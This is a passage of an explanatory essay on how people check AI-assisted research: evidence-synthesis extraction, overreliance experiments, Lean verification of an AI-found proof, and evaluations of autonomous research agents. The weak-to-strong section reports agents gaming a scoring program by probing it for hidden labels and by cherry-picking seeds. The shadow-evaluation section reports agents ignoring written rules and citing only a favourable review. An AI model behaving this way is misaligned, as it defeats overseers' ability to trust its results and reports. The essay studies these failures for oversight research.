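A larger study called CESAR should help separate the AI's contribution from the human's. It compares fully automated work, AI work with human involvement, and the usual human-only process on three tasks: screening titles and abstracts, screening full papers, and extracting data. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which the researchers adapted from drug trials that test several treatments against one control group. They can drop a tool that performs badly, or add a new one, without restarting the study.

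According to Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the study begins with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which Cochrane chose from 48 submissions. The team plans to use them in updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. It will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results change, and will trace how extraction errors affect the pooled results and certainty ratings. Gartlehner discloses in the slides that RTI International, the research institute where he also works, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge.

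The rules for dropping a tool are strict. A data extraction tool, for example, fails if it finds less than 90% of the required data, or if the upper end of its confidence interval is below 98%. If the researchers measure this as they did in 2025, both methods in the earlier study would have failed, including the one that used only people. The thresholds come from a survey of what users expect of AI.

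Cochrane was aiming for results in the latter part of 2026. As of early December, the team appears to have published the design but no findings.

### Sending disagreements to a person

In these extraction studies, a person looks at everything the AI extracts. An approach that takes less work is to show a person only the items on which two AI systems differ. Ahuja and colleagues credit this idea to Khan and colleagues, who found that agreement between two language models separated accurate extractions from inaccurate ones. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus were 94% accurate on items where they agreed.

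In EviSearch, the system that Ahuja and colleagues built, about 27% of the cells in the review queue contained errors. Their figures imply that a table of 1,000 cells would have about 42 errors among the 156 cells in the queue and about 63 among the other 844, or roughly 7%. A person checking the queue would therefore come across errors almost four times as often as a person checking the rest of the table.

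Ahuja and colleagues estimate that reviewing the queue would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of cells at random. Reaching 98.0% would require reviewing 63% of the table. All these estimates assume the reviewer corrects every error in the cells they look at.

Two parts of EviSearch's design could help other systems. A separate AI step, the verifier, reads the cited page and must work out its own answer before comparing it with the extracted value, which makes it less likely to approve a number merely because it appears on the page. When the developers tried deleting values the verifier could not reproduce, 53% of the deleted values turned out to be correct, so sending such values to a person is safer than discarding them automatically.

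When two AIs extract the same data, sometimes neither has the right answer, so a person who chooses between them will be wrong. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on studies of orthopaedic surgery. At least one model was fully correct on more than 90% of fields about outcomes and study characteristics, but on only about 84% of fields about patients and details of the surgery. Most of the failures were partial, such as an omitted range, and a reviewer could fill in what was missing from the original study.

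Reviewers also use disagreement between models to choose which records a person should screen. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), models from DeepSeek and Mistral screened the same abstracts separately, and people resolved the differences.

AI systems can also check people. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), reviewers compared their own decisions with those of language models and found human errors that could have made them miss relevant studies. They recommend using a model as an outside opinion that prompts people to look again.

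### When people accept the AI's mistakes

People miss some of the errors they look at, although the EviSearch estimates assume they correct every one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how many they miss by asking 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, of which about 30% were wrong.

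Each participant saw the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, or an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right. Participants who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower than the other groups', but they caught far fewer of the wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Time per judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
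|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures. If *b* is the share of wrong answers that people accept, the acceptance rate minus the accuracy equals 0.3 × (2*b* − 1). For the AI explanations, this difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *b* is about 0.6 and people caught only about 40% of the wrong answers.

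Overall accuracy could be even more misleading in a real review, where fewer of the answers would be wrong. Suppose 9% of the extracted values are wrong and people behave as they did in the experiment. Those who see AI explanations would judge 93% of the values correctly, compared with 89% for those who read the article. But they would let through 5.4 errors per 100 values instead of 2.4. Their overall accuracy would be higher only because they rarely reject correct values. Rejecting a correct value takes a reviewer some time but does not put an error into the review.

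The size of the effect may not carry over to reviews. The participants were not experts and had little stake in the results. The researchers also told them that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes it argued against a wrong answer anyway. A tool that looked for errors would probably have misled people less. But some of the planted errors should have been easy to catch, such as the AI placing a Scottish study in Canada.

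The three groups differed mostly on answers that summarised or listed several points, such as an article's main finding. They were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a study's location. This matters for AI scientists because the conclusions of a research project are more like summaries than short facts.

A careless check would remove most of the benefit of sending disagreements to a person. If reviewers caught 74% of the errors in EviSearch's queue, final accuracy would be about 94.3% instead of 95.2%. If they caught 40%, accuracy would be about 93.1%, roughly what a perfect reviewer would achieve by checking the same number of randomly chosen cells. These are rough illustrations, since reviewers may be more alert when they know the AI agents disagreed.

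Two other experiments found that AI suggestions sway people's judgements in tasks similar to those in a review. In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 977 people screened abstracts after an AI recommended them, advised against them, or gave no opinion. The AI's opinion consistently biased their decisions, while the journal's prestige had little influence. Advice against a study is especially risky in a review, because nobody is likely to reread a study that both the AI and the person have rejected.

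In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants' attitude to AI was the best predictor of how well they did. Sceptics caught errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the AI. A team could therefore improve its checks by choosing who does them, although a sceptic might also waste time on correct answers.

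Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but experts still often follow them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The simulated suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, so these figures do not predict error rates in hospitals.

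The way a tool presents its output may also help. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when the software makes them think before accepting a suggestion. A data extraction tool could ask the reviewer to find the number in the paper before it shows the AI's value, though this would reduce the time saved by using AI.

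### Evidence for requiring human oversight

Four organisations that set standards for reviews nonetheless require human oversight when reviewers use AI. They are Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which cover health care, social policy and the environment. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. It asks them to report any AI use that makes or suggests judgements, and holds them ultimately responsible for the result.

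The 2025 extraction study supports part of this policy. It found that an AI with a human checker was at least as accurate as people alone, so a review team that works this way is not obviously lowering its standards. But the study did not compare the combination with an unchecked AI. EviSearch's figures show what a perfect reviewer could add, and the experiments on overreliance show that real people may add much less. Human oversight could mean anything from reading every source paper to clicking "accept", and the evidence supports requiring a particular kind of check more than it supports simply requiring that a person be involved.

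Responsibility is a separate reason for the requirement. If a faulty review leads a hospital to choose the wrong treatment, readers need to know who vouched for the review. This is a reason to name a responsible person even if that person would have caught none of the AI's errors, so it does not show that the person's check works.

The evidence for the requirement would be weaker in open-ended research. In all the extraction studies, a checker could open the paper and find the right value. A checker can't look up why an AI scientist's classifier improved, so they have to judge the argument or run another experiment.

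### Judging work without an answer key

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports a well-known early experiment. It proposes testing oversight on tasks where specialists succeed but neither ordinary people nor the AI can do well alone. The ordinary people stand in for supervisors of a future AI that knows more than they do. They have to judge the AI's answers without knowing the right ones, and the researchers score them against the specialists' answers.

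In a first trial, the researchers gave participants multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. Participants could talk to an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone. The researchers called the method a trivial baseline and found the result encouraging.

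The 2025 and 2026 experiments show that such help can also make people worse at noticing errors. These results may be compatible with the 2022 result, because the tasks differ. In the 2022 experiment, people did poorly without the assistant, so even an unreliable one could help them a lot. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read the article already judged 86% of answers correctly, and an AI explanation mainly gave them a reason to stop checking. The 2022 participants could also ask the assistant questions, while those in 2026 read a fixed explanation. Someone supervising an AI scientist may be in either position, depending on how well they know the field.

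Even the 2022 design requires someone to know the answer. For a new research result, the closest thing to a specialist's verdict is usually peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. One way to test peer review without an answer key is to review the same papers twice.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014, and repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. In both years, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

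If each committee accepts 23 of every 100 papers and they disagree on 23, about 11 or 12 of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected, which is half of the first committee's list. By chance alone, they would disagree on about 35 papers, so Cohen's kappa is 1 − 23/35, or about 0.35. That is close to the 0.36 that Gandhi and colleagues found between two human teams' overall risk-of-bias ratings, so experts judging a whole research paper agreed about as well as experts judging the reliability of a single trial.

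The experiment also gives a lower limit on mistakes. If each paper had a right decision, at least one committee would be wrong whenever the two disagreed, so their average error rate would be at least 11.5%, half the 23% disagreement rate. The experiment gives no upper limit, because both committees could accept the same bad paper. Many disagreements probably did not involve mistakes, since reviewers also weigh how new and interesting a paper is, and the conference has to reject many sound papers.

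This makes passing peer review weak evidence about any single paper by an AI scientist. A group that submits many AI-written papers will get some accepted partly by luck. It would help more to have several reviewers look for specific faults, such as an unfair comparison, and record them so that others can check whether they are real.

Researchers could test this by planting known faults in AI-written papers, such as a weak rival method in place of a strong one, or an unfavourable run missing from the analysis. As with errors planted in an AI scientist's logs, the result would mean little unless the faults were as subtle as real ones. Irons and colleagues faced the same problem because all 15 of the AI's original answers were right, so they had to ask it for wrong ones.

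Jay Patel, a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland, is gathering experiments that compare AI models, and teams of people and AI, with human experts at evaluating research reports. Patel has identified 38 reports so far but has not combined their findings. Experiments that treat the experts' judgments as correct will not reveal faults that the experts missed.

### Which checks researchers tested only against known answers

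Most evidence on how well people catch AI errors comes from tasks with a known answer, even when the participants could not see it.

| Practice | Where the right answers came from |
|---|---|
| A person verifies every extracted value | A reference standard and blinded adjudicators |
| A person reviews only the disagreements | Values that clinicians had extracted from each paper |
| People check answers using passages or AI explanations | An AI wrote both right and wrong answers on request, and a researcher checked them |
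| Non-experts question an unreliable assistant | Existing test questions |
| Two committees judge the same paper | No right answers, so the organisers could measure only consistency |

The first three practices could still work on the parts of an AI scientist's project that can be checked against a definite record, such as whether a reported score matches the log. For the rest, researchers need answers that somebody knows but the AI cannot look up. Scientists with unpublished papers can grade an AI's work on the questions those papers address. Researchers can also use projects in which the AI chooses its own method but a computer or an experiment can check the result.

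## AI research with an open method and a checkable result

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, however its author found it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Nobody had prescribed the method, the sources or the stages of the work. Yet within a day, people who had not read the proof had good reason to be sure it was correct.

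### A proof that nobody reads through

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant, rather than an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 197 days. A version in ordinary prose would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first gave a figure of more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that it was a joke.

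A Lean user states a theorem and then writes a proof of it. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results under fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result using four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean.

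- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported this, and all obtained the same raw proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
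- The proof is valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the raw file.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately on servers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

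A proof checker can have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

Breitner nonetheless built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

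A checker that Claude wrote helped approve a proof that Claude wrote. This resembles a panel of similar models approving one another's mistakes, but with two safeguards. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and the Riemann proof also passed checkers written by third parties. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

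A sound checker also removes the danger of picking a lucky result from many attempts. One of 20 useless ideas may well pass a noisy test, but if an agent submits 20 invalid proofs, a sound checker rejects them all. Readers can therefore trust the theorem without knowing how many attempts Alpöge and Claude abandoned, though that number would be useful for learning how they found the proof.

### What people still have to read

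The Lean reference manual warns that Lean can show that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But the formal statement covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

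This slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If the author had excluded zero but limited *n* to multiples of 4, the statement would be true, and a proof that Fermat found would establish it. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had checked the whole theorem.

How much people have to read depends on the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained the definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines outside Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, the company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

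People can also wrongly assume that Lean code released with a paper checks the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290 cases, or one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

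The formal statement therefore serves the same purpose as a review's protocol by fixing what counts as success. In the Riemann case, people with no part in the proof had vetted the statement. A team that lets an AI scientist write both the statement and the proof loses this safeguard unless someone reads the statement closely.

### Research scored by a metric

Most research ends in a measurement instead of a proof. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem whose results a program could score. The problem is how to train a strong model on labels from a small, weak model, some of them wrong, so that the strong model outperforms the weak one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are.

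The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 75% using the teacher's labels closes 15 points of that 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75.

In the main test, models had to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings. Within five days they reached 0.97, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The human comparison is somewhat weak, because the researchers tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones.

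In early trials, the agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding, testing and analysing than with no workflow. Without one, they could run a small, quick test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this result at full scale, but it fits Ought's concession that less structured systems usually do better on any single metric. A supervisor who wants a checkpoint after each stage may have to accept worse results.

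### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment. The agents sent their predictions to a separate program that returned only a score, but they still found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

For maths solutions, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was often right, so it could label them without the teacher. For programming solutions, agents wrote tests and ran the code. One also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.

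Agents also extracted hidden labels from the scoring program. An agent could submit its predictions, change one of them and submit again. If the score rose, the new label was correct. With 1,000 test items and the accuracies in the example above, each correction would add 0.005 to the score. Agents tested labels this way for the five items they were least sure about, which would have raised the score only slightly, but they had unlimited submissions and could have tested more.

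Another method was to train many versions of a model from different random starting points and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 100 versions are all 70% accurate, and a program scores each on 1,000 items. If their errors are unrelated, the best one would score about 73.6% by luck alone. The performance gap recovered would rise from 0.50 to 0.68 without any improvement in the method. In practice, versions of one model share many errors, so the gain would be smaller.

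None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The usual remedy, testing on somewhat different data, failed for the maths and programming sets because the shortcuts also worked on that data.

This differs from the Lean case, where a wrong proof cannot earn partial credit. A metric rewards anything that raises it, so it can replace human judgement only to the extent that it rises when, and only when, the research improves. Wen and colleagues chose the chat data for the main search because it was hard to game, so people had judged how far to trust each metric before any agent started work.

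### Whether the winning methods held up elsewhere

A better test is to try a method on a new dataset. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat data to the maths and programming data, changing only the methods' settings. The top-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

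They also tried a method in a production setting, using Anthropic's own training systems and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 on the chat data but was not the winning one. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out the large model's knowledge well enough. It is therefore still unknown whether the winning method would work at scale.

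In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a broader set of scores. Their agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

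The best method for reducing deception also worked on different tests, on a model 4.5 times larger, and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. It beat ideas from experienced researchers.

Good results on several benchmarks and an audit are stronger evidence than a single good score, because a trick that works on one benchmark is less likely to work on all of them. But these tests measure how a model behaves under test, so a model that had only learned to behave well in test-like situations could do well on all of them.

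### Replication with a plan on file

Replicating a published study keeps more of a review's structure, because the claim is already chosen and the task is to find out whether it holds in new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this task in the social and behavioural sciences.

The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, explains that each agent must preregister a plan, recording in advance how it will run the replication, and then follow that plan in its analysis. The benchmark covers three stages: finding the right information, designing and running the analysis, and interpreting the results against the original claim. Agents get credit for accuracy, reasoning, keeping to their plan, and handling ambiguous or missing information.

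Scoring adherence to a plan is useful because a checker can do it without knowing the right answer. The checker compares the plan with the record of the analysis, much as someone checking a screener compares each decision with the inclusion rules. The tester can also withhold the data until the agent files its plan, though this is harder to arrange when an AI scientist works alone and a trial run takes only minutes. But adherence scores don't measure the quality of the plan, so an agent that followed a bad plan exactly would score well.

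The benchmark includes studies that do not replicate, so an agent that always confirms the original claim will make mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 published claims are true, and replications confirm 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. About 58 claims would then replicate. An agent that always answered "it replicates" would be right about 58% of the time but would miss every failed replication.

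On the same numbers, 14 of the 42 or so claims that failed to replicate would be true claims whose replications failed by chance. If a benchmark's reference answers come from one earlier replication of each study, up to a third of its "non-replicable" labels could be wrong in a case like this, and an agent would lose marks for reaching the correct conclusion.

Researchers also make choices before they write down a plan. Two competent researchers can reach different conclusions because they measure the same concept or handle unusual data points differently. The Center for Open Science is developing another benchmark to test whether agents handle such choices consistently, transparently and with justification. The ferry team addressed one such choice by repeating its analysis without the weak trial.

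### Which supports a sound checker can replace

Comparing the cases with a systematic review shows how much of a review's structure each one keeps.

| Feature of a review | Riemann proof | Weak-to-strong research | ReplicatorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | A formal statement | Raise the score | A published claim |
| Written rules | Lean's logic, for the result only | Few | The agent's own plan |
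| Bounded corpus | No | No | The original study, plus what the agent retrieves |
| Separable stages | None that a checker needs | None prescribed | Three |
| Reference answers | None | Hidden labels | Whether the claim holds |

The Riemann proof keeps the least of a systematic review's structure, yet people can be more certain of it than of the other results. A bounded corpus and reference answers help reviewers mainly by making errors recognisable, and Lean's kernel detects invalid steps without either. The weak-to-strong project had reference answers, but agents could obtain them indirectly through the score, which made the score less informative.

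All three cases keep the question fixed. An AI scientist that was free to change its question could choose an easier one, such as proving a weaker theorem or doing well on a less demanding benchmark.

### Whether the question was worth asking

Neither a kernel nor a score shows whether a question was worth the effort. In the weak-to-strong project, people chose the problem and gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. When Wen and colleagues omitted the directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own predictions, and progress was slower. Nine agents built on the same model brought much less variety than nine independent researchers might. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), choosing the directions was the only meaningful role left for people in this research.

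On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a deeper version of this concern in a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a useful landmark because people could rarely solve it without new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught. If AI companies treat such problems as benchmarks, they can get solutions without gaining the understanding that used to come with them.

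The Riemann proof, released ten weeks later, fits this description. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but the guide itself does not prove any of them outright.

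The medallists' argument resembles the problem of a gamed metric, except that nobody has cheated. The proof is correct and answers exactly the question mathematicians asked, but an answer no longer guarantees the insight that used to come with it.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but not all mathematicians agree with it. Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, argues in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematicians fall along a spectrum. Some want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He does not want to tell the second group that their priorities are wrong.

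*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) adds two objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters most but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results.

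Nguyen's point is persuasive for a theorem that people only want to use, because Lean's guarantee holds whether or not anyone understands the proof. It is weaker when people have to decide what to study next, because that depends on knowing why something is true. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what mathematicians have received for new proofs. Such explanations would be harder to check than proofs, since no kernel can check whether a reader has understood.

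Tests could also influence which research gets done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. If they are right, questions with a sound test will be answered first, whether or not they matter most.

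## Unpublished research questions graded by their authors

Most open questions in science have no proof checker or score to judge an answer by, and the best available judge is often a person who has already spent months on the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such people as graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had that paper's authors grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders knew the subject far better than a typical conference reviewer. The researchers reported all their runs, not only the best ones.

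### Two questions and six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds only when accuracy drops, and explain why the alarm works better on these models than on others.

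The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and advised on how much computing the work would need. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose framework for long tasks. It had $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, rented graphics processors for experiments, and full web access. It could also start subagents, helper agents with their own instructions.

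The agents originally had five days. Both handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", with a list of what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them a sixth day. The researchers also worked around a bug in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were close to unreadable.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject). Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the Personas paper's originality. Africa called the choice of experiments "bizarre", and both graders found the writing very hard to follow.

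The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but neither agent did. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

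Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out what went wrong in between, and identified five failures.

- Poor judgement of the standard. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had mostly invented or picked by hand, then presented the failures as findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, saw them fail and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
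- Uncreative responses to criticism. When a reviewer found a flaw in the design, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.
- Little backtracking. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction in the days that remained.
- Poor use of resources. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.
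- Instruction drift. The agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Some of the study's co-authors think the underlying cause is a lack of creativity, while others think it is faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early belief.

### Written rules that did not hold

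Instruction drift matters for oversight because several of reviewers' practices depend on written rules. In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too early, so the researchers told them to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had some basic positive results from the first, and it dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day but still settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

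A review protocol works partly because an outside checker can hold the screeners to it. In the shadow evaluations, the agent drew up the schedule and another AI agent could grant the exemption, so the agent could depart from the plan without approval from anyone outside the system.

Some of the broken rules would be easy to enforce. A program can count pages and reject a ten-page paper. A program could also lock the writing tools for 48 hours, but an agent could spend that time repeating the same weak experiment. The 48-hour rule was a proxy for giving each rival idea a fair test, a requirement that is much harder to write down.

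The agents may have broken some rules because the rules were no longer in the text they were working from. A project of several days produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software condenses the earlier parts and can lose instructions. The OpenClaw bug made this worse by forcing 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor, but two runs on different questions are too few to be sure.

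Repeating the instructions does not seem to be enough, though. In a later run with a different model, the agent reread a file containing nearly all of them at every turn and still submitted a draft with misformatted figures and no appendices. After the pilot runs, the researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the framework, but it gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules around without addressing the main problems.

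### AI reviewers with nothing good to review

Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised many of the same objections that the human experts raised.

| Paper | Human expert | Agent's own AI reviewer |
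|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | Scoring a trait by counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals cannot show that none would work | Six failed statistics cannot show that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The agent rebuilt a rival method although its code was public | The comparison rests on rebuilt versions, not the released code |

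The AI reviewer differed from the experts mainly in emphasis. It listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. If two of a review's 20 objections are fatal, an agent that resolves the 15 easiest can report that it has resolved three quarters of them, but the paper will be no closer to publication.

Risk-of-bias assessment has a rule for this problem. Under RoB 2, a trial at high risk of bias in any one domain is at high risk overall, however well it does in the other four. Similarly, an AI reviewer could be required to name the one objection that would be enough to reject the paper, and the agent could be required to answer it before doing anything else. Someone would still have to check that the reviewer had named the right objection.

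Both agents also gave too much weight to a favourable review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the subagent were far more critical. Both agents cited the favourable review in their final reports. A systematic review team would send such a disagreement to a third person, but here the agent whose paper was under review decided which reviewer to believe.

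Kirgis and colleagues point out that their study cannot establish whether the stricter AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have had the same record. The study had no positive control (a case where a working test should give a positive result), which here would have been a good paper.

The two rejections are weak evidence of whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad. Suppose, for illustration, that a discerning reviewer rejects 90% of bad papers and an indiscriminate one rejects everything. The discerning reviewer would reject both of these papers 81% of the time and the indiscriminate one 100% of the time, so the rejections only slightly favor the indiscriminate reviewer. The fifteen rounds add little, since they were all versions of the same two papers.

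The study contains two signs of error. The lenient tool recommended accepting early versions of papers that the experts later rejected. The subagent usually gave a verdict of "Weak Reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts, and Kirgis and colleagues think harsher scores might have pushed the agents to change course.

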